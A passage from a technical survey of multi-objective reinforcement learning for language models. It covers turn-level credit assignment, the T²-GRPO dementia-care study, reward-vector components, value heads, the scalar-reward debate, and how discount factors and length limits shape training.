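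The mask is easy to forget because a language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it did not write. Without a mask, an update after the wrong guess would make the model less likely to predict the customer's complaint, without changing how often customers complain. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a database agent, warns that unmasked training would also reward memorising the database's contents. It removes the environment's tokens from the importance ratio as well as the loss, but keeps them in the context so that the model can use them in later turns. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large gradient spikes when environments return unexpected text that is not masked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask alongside the trajectory and stopping the program if their lengths differ.

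The derivation does not determine whether these tokens should be masked during supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions. One version of each model learned to predict only the agent's turns, and the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. Both versions then received the same GRPO training, with no loss for predicting output. On 89 terminal tasks, learning to predict output raised the 4B model's success rate with one attempt from 5.6% to 7.2%. The 8B model's rate fell from 12.3% to 11.0% with one attempt but rose from 23.6% to 27.0% with sixteen. The reported uncertainties cover repeated attempts, not repeated training runs, so the difference in effect between model sizes may be partly noise. The result is compatible with masking in GRPO, because supervised prediction teaches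 the model what its commands do, whereas an unmasked policy gradient would raise or lower the probability of the terminal's output depending on whether the agent succeeded.

### Credit across turns

With a single response, the token advantages add up exactly to the response's advantage, but when replies are random or facts are hidden, part of the return is luck. Suppose a GRPO group contains four trajectories: two that check, one that guesses right, and one that guesses wrong. The mean return is (0.75, −2.5, −0.25). Subtracting it gives the right guess an advantage of (+0.25, +0.5, +0.25), so it looks better than average on all three objectives. The wrong guess gets (−0.75, +0.5, −0.75).

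The model had the same information when it made each guess, so the average of their two advantages, (−0.25, +0.5, −0.25), is the true advantage of guessing. Guessing saves calls but lowers success and safety. An exact turn-level advantage would assign this vector to both guesses and zero to the search in turn 1, which was the same in all four trajectories. GRPO instead gives that search three different advantages, one for checking and one for each kind of guess. These cancel over the four trajectories but add noise.

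Wei and colleagues tested how much turn-level credit helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia in one turn and answer a trivia question in the next, and compared three reward schemes:

- With a reward only for the outcome, the model answered no validation question exactly and earned nothing for tool use.
- With the search and outcome rewards added into one score per trajectory, it answered 33.5% exactly.
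- With separate advantages for each turn, it answered 50.1% exactly.

In the last scheme, the search turn gets credit for both the search and the final answer, while the answer turn gets credit only for the answer. A bad answer no longer gets credit for a good search before it. The reward for search results was nearly the same in the last two schemes, at 0.37 and 0.39 out of 0.5, so most of the gain came from better answers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of turn-level credit, because the last scheme also normalises the search and outcome rewards separately.

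The method takes a lot of computation for long conversations. To compare alternative responses in the same state, it samples G continuations at every turn except the last, so K turns require G^(K−1) trajectories. With G = 8, two turns need 8 trajectories and four turns need 512. PPO avoids this branching by using a value network for its baselines.

Turn-level and token-level credit can also be combined. Chen and colleagues subtract the mean token advantage within each response from each token's advantage, then scale the result and add it to the turn's advantage. This redistributes credit among the tokens in a turn without changing the turn's average. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the method reached 72.8% success, compared with 67.4% for token advantages alone and 59.8% for turn advantages alone. Adding the two without subtracting the mean gave 55.0%. Turn advantages alone reached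 68.0% when the value network was also trained only on turns, so part of the gap comes from how the network was trained.

Better credit assignment also depends on good scores for individual turns. Zhu and colleagues found that exact action values improved training on FrozenLake, a small grid game, especially when the agent had few turns. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark with no exact scores for individual steps, PPO and a method with step-level comparisons performed about as well as ordinary GRPO.

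Success over a whole trajectory can also hide worse individual decisions. In the same study, GRPO training on a multi-turn coding task raised the trajectory reward by 0.331 but lowered the average score of single steps by 0.097. Given identical states, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases, but this rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted an error. Training had mainly improved the model's ability to recover from errors, which helps when the agent can rewrite its code but not when it wrongly takes an action it can't undo, such as cancelling an order.

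### T²-GRPO

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, combine turn-level and trajectory-level rewards in T²-GRPO, which they published in June 2026. They train a 9B Qwen model to talk with a simulated dementia patient for up to ten turns. The patient's true condition is the hidden state, and the model sees only the dialogue and notes on behaviour, such as "crying" or "nodding". There are five reward channels:

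| Channel | What it measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, 0 to 8 | Progress on the care task and handling of the patient's confusion | Once per trajectory |
| Fit, 0 to 8 | Respectful care suited to the patient's state | Once per trajectory |
| Terminal state, 0 to 4 | Calm and acceptance in the last three turns | Once per trajectory |
| Distress | The drop in distress on a scale from 0 to 3 | Every turn |
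| Resistance | The drop in resistance on a scale from 0 to 3 | Every turn |

A larger language model scores the trajectory channels. Fixed rules compute the turn channels from the simulator's notes and the patient's words, which avoids calling a judge at every turn.

The algorithm samples ten trajectories per scenario and ranks them separately on each channel. The ranks run from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best, and tied trajectories share their middle rank. For turn channels, it compares the trajectories still running at the same turn number. Each turn's advantage is the equally weighted sum of its two turn ranks and its trajectory's three ranks.

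Ranking only partly avoids penalising tied trajectories when one outlier raises the mean, although Song and colleagues argue that it avoids this. If one of ten trajectories reduces distress and nine change nothing, ordinary standardisation gives +3 to the one and −0.33 to each of the others, while ranking gives +1 and −0.11. The ratio is the same in both cases because the scores sum to zero. Ranking does limit how much a single outlier can outweigh the other channels.

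Comparing by turn number also ignores how the histories differ. Suppose one assistant calms a patient from distress level 3 to 0 in the first turn, while another does so in the second. The first assistant then ranks lower in the second turn because its patient is already calm.

The per-turn distress rewards add up to the opening distress minus the closing distress. Song and colleagues say that, before ranking, rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged. Without discounting, that guarantee requires the closing term to be the same for every trajectory. Here it varies, so the rewards change the objective by adding a preference for a calm ending, which is sensible in dementia care.

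Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored the trained assistants on 200 new scenarios. The baseline, GDPO, normalises each reward separately but does not assign credit to individual turns.

| Method | Care quality, 0 to 1 | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with turn-level credit | 0.78 | 7.1% |
| GDPO with safety veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

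Turn-level credit mostly improved care quality, and the veto accounts for most of the drop in violations. Caregivers and other experts also preferred T²-GRPO's responses in paired comparisons. However, training and testing used the same simulator, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to that simulator rather than skills that would help real patients.

The veto overrides all five channels. If a separate judge finds a serious violation, such as agreeing that a patient should take a second dose, every turn in that trajectory gets an advantage of −16. A safe trajectory's advantage cannot fall below −5, so good care elsewhere in a trajectory cannot make up for a violation.

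To motivate the veto, Song and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which GDPO ranks an unsafe trajectory with a goal reward of 8 above a safe one with 5. The higher goal reward may not be enough to produce this ranking. If goal scores have a standard deviation of 2, the unsafe trajectory leads by 1.5 on goal reward after normalisation. A yes-or-no safety score has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the safe trajectory leads by at least 2 on safety. The unsafe trajectory ranks higher only if goal scores are less spread out or if it also does better on other channels. Both are possible, so the concern is valid.

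The veto creates its own credit assignment problem. In the lamp example, it would penalise the harmless search in turn 1 as heavily as the wrong cancellation in turn 2.

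## The reward vector and its value functions

Many reward vectors for language models, including T²-GRPO's, combine rewards from a judge model with rewards computed by fixed rules. A component's source determines its range and how far developers can trust it.

### What the components are

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, describe a method for mathematics, tutoring and human values such as helpfulness. They score both partial and finished responses, and how they score them depends on what they can check.

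| Component | Source of the score | Range | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical correctness | A score for the step, plus a discounted check of the final answer | 0 to 2, if step scores run from 0 to 1 | Errors in the step labels |
| Engagement in a mathematical explanation | A judge model rates several completions, and the majority decides | 0 or 1 | Biases of the judge |
| Quality of a tutoring turn | A judge model rates the dialogue so far | The judge's scale | One noisy rating, with no completions to average |
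| Helpfulness and similar values | A reward model trained on pairs of complete responses | Any real number | Partial responses are unlike its training data |

Shen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for scoring partial responses with reward models trained only on complete ones. They accept the same mismatch for helpfulness because general answers have no clear steps to label.

Even domains with checkable answers produce unreliable labels. A common way to label a mathematical step is to sample several completions from it and mark the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. Suppose a step contains an error, but the model recovers from it in one completion out of ten. With eight completions, the chance that at least one reaches the right answer is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, so this method marks the faulty step correct more than half the time.

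The majority rule for engagement is stricter. If every completion is engaging and the judge labels each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, a majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't remove a bias that affects every verdict, such as a preference for long answers.

Other recipes add format checks, which give 0 or 1, and length, which is an exact token count. Rubric items are specific questions about a response, such as whether it cites a source, and a judge model usually answers them. A safety classifier typically outputs a probability between 0 and 1. These numbers are not comparable across components, which matters when an update combines them. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores.

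### Rewards at the end, per step and per token

A check of the final answer has to wait for the end of the response, whereas a process reward model can score each step and an error detector can penalise an exact token. Shen and colleagues combine step scores with the final check. For step t of n, they compute

r̃_t = r_t + γ^(n−t) z

where r_t is the step's own score and z is 1 if the finished solution is correct and 0 otherwise. They average this quantity over several completions and train the process reward model to predict the average. With γ = 0.9, a sound second step in a five-step solution that ends correctly gets 1 + 0.9³ = 1.73. These scores are useful for choosing between candidate steps, but a training algorithm should not add them up as rewards. Over the five steps, the bonuses for one correct answer sum to 4.1, so the answer would count about four times.

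Another option is to divide one score for the whole response among its tokens. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each token contributed to a reward model's output. Without discounting, any division that preserves the total leaves the return of every response unchanged, so it can change the course of learning but not the optimal policy.

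On a dataset of helpful dialogue, PPO reached an average reward of 5.94 when the whole score came at the end of the response. It reached 5.91 with SHAP, 5.86 with LIME, and 6.58 with a tuned mixture of the two. On a second dataset, responses from the tuned mixture beat those of the starting model 64.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% when the whole score came at the end. The rate was only 51.1% for a mixture of SHAP and attention weights, so the benefit depends heavily on the choice of mixture.

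He, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that training does not need token rewards. They prove that a score for the whole response gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient under the true token rewards, even if those rewards are unknown.

The proof uses the fact that a baseline may depend on the state. The exact gradient multiplies each token's term by the expected reward from that token onward. Rewards from earlier tokens depend only on the state, so adding them leaves the average gradient unchanged. The sum of past and future rewards is the score of the whole response.

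For example, suppose the first token, "Sunlight", receives 0.3 of the correctness score immediately. Response A receives another 0.6 later, and response B receives another 0.1. An update based on whole scores credits the second token with 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B, instead of 0.6 and 0.1. The extra 0.3 is the same for both continuations, so it favours neither. The same is true of brevity or any other component.

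The theorem assumes that the response's score equals the sum of the true token rewards, with any discounting applied. This is demanding because if a flawed reasoning step has a true reward of −0.5, the response's score must include that −0.5, and a checker that reads only the final answer will miss it. The theorem concerns the average update, so it is compatible with the finding by Zhong and colleagues that informative token scores can greatly reduce the number of trials.

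He and colleagues extend the result to GRPO and treat its division by the standard deviation as a change in the learning rate, which is correct for a single prompt. But the standard deviation differs across prompts, so the division changes how much weight each prompt gets, and the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

### The KL penalty as a component

Many PPO implementations include the per-token KL penalty in the reward. Treating its coefficient β as one of the weights makes −log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)) another component of the reward vector.

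The earlier reference model opens with "Ocean" only a quarter of the time, so this third component is −log 2 = −0.69 for C and D and +0.41 for A and B. Response C therefore has the return vector (0.1, 0.9, −0.69). The component can be positive for a single response, but its average over the four is −0.14. This average is minus the KL divergence, so it can never be positive.

The KL component of C's reward changes whenever the policy does, unlike the other components. C's correctness, for example, stays at 0.1 throughout training. By definition, a MOMDP has a fixed reward function, so the KL penalty fits this definition only while the policy is fixed.

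Policy-gradient algorithms can still treat the penalty as an ordinary reward, even though it depends on the policy. This dependence adds a term, −E[∇log π], to the gradient of the penalty's expected value, but the term is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one.

### The Bellman equation, one component at a time

The Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For a fixed policy π it reads

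V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

With several objectives, V^π and R are vectors, and the equation holds for each component separately. For example, the equation for correctness contains only correctness rewards and values. Evaluating a policy on d objectives is therefore equivalent to d ordinary evaluations of the same policy, so the standard methods and their guarantees still apply.

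In the running example, the value after "Sunlight" is the average of the vectors for A and B, (0.65, 0.25). The value after "Ocean" is (0.2, 0.6), and the value at the prompt is the average of these two, (0.425, 0.425). A weighted sum of a value vector's components equals the value under a single reward that combines the components with the same weights. At equal weights, the value after "Sunlight" is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.45.

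To find the best policy, ordinary reinforcement learning replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

V*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ]

This step fails for vectors because Pareto dominance only partially orders them. After "Sunlight", the model can reach (0.9, 0.1) or (0.4, 0.4), and neither dominates the other.

One can instead keep every vector that no other dominates. After "Ocean", both C and D survive, because D is more correct and C is briefer. At the prompt, B is also available and dominates D, which leaves A, B and C. The method is sound, but the sets can grow quickly. With two choices per step and no eliminations, 20 steps produce over a million vectors.

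### Why separate optima do not add up

Taking the maximum of each component separately gives (0.9, 0.9) at the prompt, which no response achieves. In general, let w₁, …, w_d be non-negative weights. For any policy π and any state,

Σ_i w_i V_i^π ≤ Σ_i w_i V_i*

because V_i* is the best value that any policy can achieve on objective i. The right-hand side does not depend on π, so the inequality also holds for the policy that maximises the left-hand side. The best value of the weighted sum is therefore at most the weighted sum of the separate best values. The two are equal only if a single policy is best on every objective with a positive weight.

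At equal weights, the four responses score 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, so the best weighted sum is 0.5. The best value for correctness alone is 0.9, from A, and the best value for brevity alone is 0.9, from C. The weighted sum of these two values is 0.9.

This matters to anyone who trains a value function for each objective and combines them later. If all the value functions describe the same policy, the weighted sum is exact. If each describes the best policy for its own objective, the sum is too high, and by different amounts in different states:

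| After the first token | Best correctness | Best brevity | Combined at equal weights | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.9 (A) | 0.4 (B) | 0.65 | 0.5 (A) |
| Ocean | 0.3 (D) | 0.9 (C) | 0.60 | 0.5 (C) |

The two openings are equally good, but the combined value is higher for "Sunlight". With weights of 0.48 on correctness and 0.52 on brevity, "Ocean" is better, because C scores 0.516 and A scores 0.484. The combined value is still higher for "Sunlight", at 0.64 against 0.612.

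That mistake lowers the reward by only 0.03, but others can lower it more. Suppose one opening can lead to either (1, 0) or (0, 1), while another always leads to (0.9, 0.9). At equal weights, combining the best value of each reward gives 1 for the first opening and 0.9 for the second. A model that chooses by these combined values takes the first opening and gets 0.5 instead of 0.9.

*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of separate value functions to guide a model's choice of tokens. It first trains every value function on responses from the same reference policy, for which the weighted sum is exact. In later rounds, each value function learns from a policy guided towards its own objective, so the sum's error can grow.

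A KL penalty limits the error by keeping these policies close to one another. In the running example, with β = 1 and the original policy as reference, the best value of the weighted sum, penalty included, is 0.43, and the weighted sum of the separate best values is 0.47, so the penalty reduces the gap from 0.4 to 0.04. In tests with 100 prompts per dataset, MAVIS matched or exceeded models that PPO had fine-tuned for specific weights, so the error did not prevent good results in those tests.

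### One value head per objective

Carleton and colleagues use a separate small language model for each objective and replace its output layer with one that predicts a single number. Developers can then add an objective without retraining the existing value models, but every new objective adds another network to run.

The objectives can instead share one network, which takes less compute and memory than a separate network for each. The shared network turns the text so far into a list of numbers h(s), and a small output layer for each objective, called a value head, computes V_i(s) = a_i · h(s) + b_i. Training minimises the sum of the heads' squared errors. If h(s) has 4,096 entries, each extra head adds only 4,097 parameters. However, the objectives can require conflicting changes to the shared network, and one with a large numerical range can dominate its training.

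If the shared network is fixed and a separate value head for each objective is fit to the same data by least squares, the weighted sum of the heads' predictions equals the prediction of one head trained on the weighted reward. Separate heads therefore do not automatically make the combined value more accurate. They are useful because developers can see which objectives a state is good or bad for, and can reweight the values without retraining. Reweighting gives the value of the current policy under the new weights, but finding the best policy for those weights requires further training.

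The policy update can also use separate estimates directly. *One Model for All* (He, Yang et al., 2026) computes one advantage per reward in PPO and weights the advantages by a user's stated preferences.

Shen and colleagues instead put the heads on the policy. Each objective has an output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary, and a weighted sum of these scores determines the next-token probabilities. A policy head has far more parameters than a value head. If h(s) has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, each policy head has about 524 million parameters.

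### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a scalar reward could give rise to intelligence and all its abilities. They held that a scalar can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that multi-objective methods solve special cases of a general problem. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that scalar reward is the special case, since a scalar is a vector with one component. They added that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and that a scalar cannot represent some preferences.

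The objection to weighted sums does not rule out other scalar rewards. A scorer that sees the finished response can combine the response's scores by any rule. For example, taking the lower of correctness and brevity gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so B ranks first, although it never has the highest weighted sum. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) contains a more general construction, which gives a reward of +1 for each action that a chosen deterministic policy would take and −1 for any other. A scalar reward is therefore sufficient for any such policy, but developers would already have to know the right action in every state.

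Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences a scalar reward can express. They start from four classical axioms for preferences over random outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not reverse their order.
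- Continuity: an option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some random mixture of them.

Under a fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The five axioms together are equivalent to the existence of a scalar reward that depends only on the latest step.

The fifth axiom matters little for language models. The first four guarantee a utility for every history, so the reward for a step can be the change in utility it causes. In general, this reward depends on the full history, which is available in the token-level process because each state contains the full text.

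Independence is a more serious restriction. Suppose a company scores each policy by the lower of its average correctness and average brevity over many conversations. Giving A half the time and C half the time produces averages of 0.5 and 0.5, so the mixture scores higher than any single response would if given every time. Under a scalar reward, the mixture earns the average of the rewards for A and C, so it can never beat both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that scalar rewards of the usual kind cannot express most multi-objective tasks.

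Completeness can fail too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that scalar rewards exclude goals that people cannot compare. Someone might have no preference between A and C, and still have none after A's correctness rises from 0.9 to 0.91. A scalar reward cannot represent this attitude, because if A and C had equal rewards, any improvement to A would make it better than C.

The reply by Vamplew and colleagues gives lexicographic preferences as another example, in which any gain in correctness outweighs every gain in brevity. The scalar 100 × correctness + brevity ranks the four responses correctly, but it can misrank random policies because their average correctness can be arbitrarily close. A policy with average correctness 0.501 and average brevity 0.1 scores 50.2, while one with averages of 0.500 and 0.6 scores 50.6, although the first is more correct. Lexicographic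 preferences violate continuity, so no multiplier ranks every pair of policies correctly. Maximising this scalar still selects A, the lexicographically best response.

Later work focuses more on who chooses the trade-off and when. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rewards separate from a utility function that turns returns into one number. In one example, a mining company might breach its contracts to explore for new deposits. Nobody knows how much a breach would damage the company's reputation, so it trains policies for several estimates of the damage. Each policy is still optimized for a single number, but the managers can compare the consequences before choosing a policy.

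In their 2021 reply, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar rewards make advanced AI more dangerous. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that develops wide-ranging abilities to collect round pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that an agent with separate objectives could explain its trade-offs and hand unfamiliar decisions back to people. However, separating the objectives does not help if developers forget to include one.

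The dementia-care experiment offers limited evidence that keeping rewards separate can make training safer. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, produced fewer safety violations than GRPO. But GDPO still combines the rewards into a single advantage before updating the model, so the result supports keeping them separate through normalisation but does not show that the final training signal must be a vector.

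## Discounting and the length of the episode

Most language model training sets the discount factor γ to 1. Processes that never end need a smaller γ to keep returns finite, but responses have a length limit, so their returns stay finite without discounting. The reward usually comes at the end of the response, and with γ = 1 it counts the same after ten tokens as after ten thousand. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason for the convention, since discounting would favor short responses over long ones.

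With a smaller γ they do lose out. A final reward of 1 after n tokens is worth γ^(n−1) at the start:

| Tokens | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Suppose response A in the running example has 1,000 tokens and B has 100. At γ = 0.999, A's correctness of 0.9 shrinks to 0.33 and B's 0.4 shrinks to 0.36, so B ranks above A on discounted correctness. If brevity is also a component of the reward vector, the discounted return penalizes length twice.

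### Hidden and explicit preferences for short answers

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out what discounting does when answers are simply right or wrong. For γ near 1, the discounted value of a policy is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct responses. Each token of a correct response therefore costs about 1 − γ, or 0.0001 at γ = 0.9999.

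A separate length reward can impose the same penalty explicitly. Developers can then track accuracy and length separately and change the penalty without redefining correctness. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests making the preference explicit in another way, by training one model with several discount factors and tying each to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible".

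Discounting a reward of zero leaves zero, so a wrong answer scores zero at any length, while a fixed penalty per token applies to every response. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time and needs 1,000 tokens for each attempt. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the expected return of an attempt is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the model does better by giving up immediately. With discounting at γ = 0.999, the expected return is 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.07, so attempting the problem is still better than giving up.

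*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this objection to per-step penalties. It also argues that discounting introduces no misleading local optima, which understates the risks. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model trained with discounting can learn to stop early and forget how to reason if it changes too fast, so they slow it down with a KL penalty towards a regularly updated reference. When wrong answers score below zero, discounting also encourages the model to make them longer, because a penalty of −1 shrinks to −0.37 after 1,000 tokens.

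Discounting need not reduce accuracy if γ is close enough to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold for γ above which the policy with the highest discounted return has the highest accuracy in the set and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses. The threshold can be very high. If one policy is right 95% of the time with 1,000 tokens and another is right 90% of the time with 200, the first has the higher discounted return only when γ^800 exceeds 0.90/0.95, which requires γ above about 0.99993.

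GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effect of discounting. Suppose one response in a group of five is correct and has 3,000 tokens. At γ = 0.999 its reward is 0.05, but after normalisation the advantages are +2 and −0.5, the same as without discounting. If all five are correct, γ = 1 gives no update, while any γ below 1 gives the shorter responses positive advantages and the longer ones negative advantages. Normalisation scales these advantages up to ordinary size even if γ is 0.99999. The pressure towards short answers therefore depends much more on how often the model succeeds than on the exact value of γ.

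### Experiments that vary γ

At least two studies from 2025 isolate discounting as a way to control length, with quite different results. Yang and colleagues still call it "largely unexplored" in their 2026 survey.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. They multiplied the correctness reward by γ once for every reasoning token and did not discount the formatting reward. Discounting over the whole response had lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or cut zeros from long numbers. When they discounted only over the reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's average response on GSM8K fell from 218 to 170 tokens while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, average length fell from 491 to 385 tokens and accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%.

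Accuracy was equal partly because of how they chose γ. For each model and dataset, they reported the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. In a separate sweep with Qwen3 1.7B, smaller values of γ reliably shortened responses but could also lower accuracy. Some larger models seemed to improve with discounting. Phi-4, for example, rose from 14.0% to 19.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, but that is a gain of fewer than two problems out of 30, and it lost about a point on a larger set of olympiad problems.

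In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave each reward its own discount factor. They trained Llama-3.1-8B using PPO with a correctness reward at the end of the response and a penalty of 0.05 on tokens in repeated passages. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 and on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | TheoremQA |
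|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 24.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 18.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 15.6 |

Discounting correctness clearly hurt the model, which at γ = 0.99 ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. With lower values of γ for correctness, the model also wrote "alternatively" more often and abandoned approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the model undervalued earlier steps because only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward. The gains from discounting only the repetition penalty are small enough to be noise.

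Their update rule supports that explanation. He and colleagues derive the exact gradient of a discounted return, in which the term for token t includes a factor of γ^(t−1) multiplied by the discounted return from that token onward. With a single reward after n tokens, that return includes a factor of γ^(n−t). The product of the two factors is γ^(n−1) for every token, so all tokens get equal credit. Yeo and colleagues' formula omits the first factor, so credit shrinks with distance from the end. At γ = 0.99, a token 500 steps before the answer gets less than 1% of the last token's credit.

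This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Ayoub and colleagues discounted the score of the whole response, so early tokens lost no credit relative to late ones. Their responses were also mostly a few hundred tokens long, whereas Yeo and colleagues allowed over 14,000.

### How γ differs from λ

PPO usually has a second parameter that shrinks distant signals, the λ of generalised advantage estimation (GAE). With γ = 1, the estimated advantage of token t is

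Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Each δ is a reward plus the change in estimated value that one token causes. At λ = 0, a token gets credit only for its own δ. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, and the token gets credit for the full return minus the estimated value of the state before it.

In the running example, "Sunlight" raises expected correctness by 0.225. The second token then adds 0.25 in response A and subtracts 0.25 in B. At λ = 0.95, the estimated advantage of "Sunlight" is 0.225 + 0.2375 = 0.4625 in A and 0.225 − 0.2375 = −0.0125 in B. The average is 0.225, as it would be for any λ. When the values are exact, λ therefore affects only the noise in the estimate, while γ changes which responses count as good.

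λ matters more when value estimates contain errors, as real ones do. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default. At that value, only 0.6% of a final reward's weight reaches a token 100 steps earlier, so updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the value network. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) therefore sets λ to 1 for training the value network and tries values from 0.9 to 1 for the policy. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, explains that lower values weaken the final signal too much for the value network, while 0.95 keeps policy updates stable. It also reports good results from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a PPO system with both γ and λ at 1. *TPPO* (2026) uses the same setting in its main experiments.

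The value network may be the bigger problem. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained one on responses from a fixed 1.5B model and compared its estimates with the average results of 20 fresh continuations from the same points. On problems new to the network, its average error was 0.169 with λ = 0.95 and 0.161 with λ = 1. Using the average score of a group of responses as the estimate, as GRPO does, gave an error of 0.164. Changing λ made little difference because the network had learned hardly more than the group average in either case.

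### When the limit cuts a response off

A length limit imposes a preference about length. A correct response earns its full reward at any length up to the limit, but a response that runs past the limit usually earns nothing because it never reaches an answer. If four responses in a group are correct and earn 1, and a fifth is unfinished and earns 0, subtracting the mean reward of 0.8 gives the unfinished response an advantage of −0.8, even without a penalty for overrunning.

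Yeo and colleagues observed this pressure in two models that received a reward of 1 for correct answers. Responses grew until many hit the limit, and training accuracy fell. The share of overlong responses then levelled off below 100%, which suggests that failures at the limit had begun to push lengths down. With the same number of training samples, a model with a context window of 8,000 tokens did better than models with 4,000 or 16,000.

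Whether zero is the right reward for an unfinished response depends on where the limit applies. If users face the same limit, running out of tokens is a real failure. Clavier and colleagues handle this by setting the discount factor to zero at the end marker and at the limit, so that no later reward counts. If developers impose the limit only to save memory during training, zero is misleading, because a response with an 80% chance of reaching the right answer in another 500 tokens gets the same score as one with almost no chance. The algorithm could instead use the value network's estimate at the cutoff, if that estimate is accurate enough.

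Developers also use the length limit deliberately. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to responses that exceed a cutoff and tightens the cutoff over successive rounds of training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses a penalty that grows with the length of the overrun, so one extra token changes the reward only slightly.

### Discounting per token and per turn

In conversations and tool use, the discount can apply to turns instead of tokens. *Turn-PPO* (2025) tested both GAE parameters at the level of turns on the WebShop shopping site and found γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 relatively stable. In a session of ten turns with 300 tokens each, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.91 at the start if γ = 0.99 applies per turn, but about 10⁻¹³ if it applies per token.

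Whether the discount applies per turn or per token also affects how the model can reduce it. A discount per turn favours fewer turns, and the model can avoid it by doing more reasoning in each one. A discount per token favours brief reasoning, but a short extra question to the customer adds almost no discount. The customer's reply adds none in either case if the process counts only the model's own decisions.

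Discounting gives penalties for harm less weight when the harm comes later. In the lamp example, cancelling the wrong order carries a penalty of 1 on the safety component. With a steep discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the penalty for the same mistake falls to 0.9 in turn 2 and 0.81 in turn 3, although the customer is no better off for the delay. A developer may therefore want to discount some objectives and not others.

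### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example of what can go wrong when objectives have different discount factors. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 on the play objective, which has γ = 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 on the work objective, which has γ = 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its discounted returns on the two objectives.

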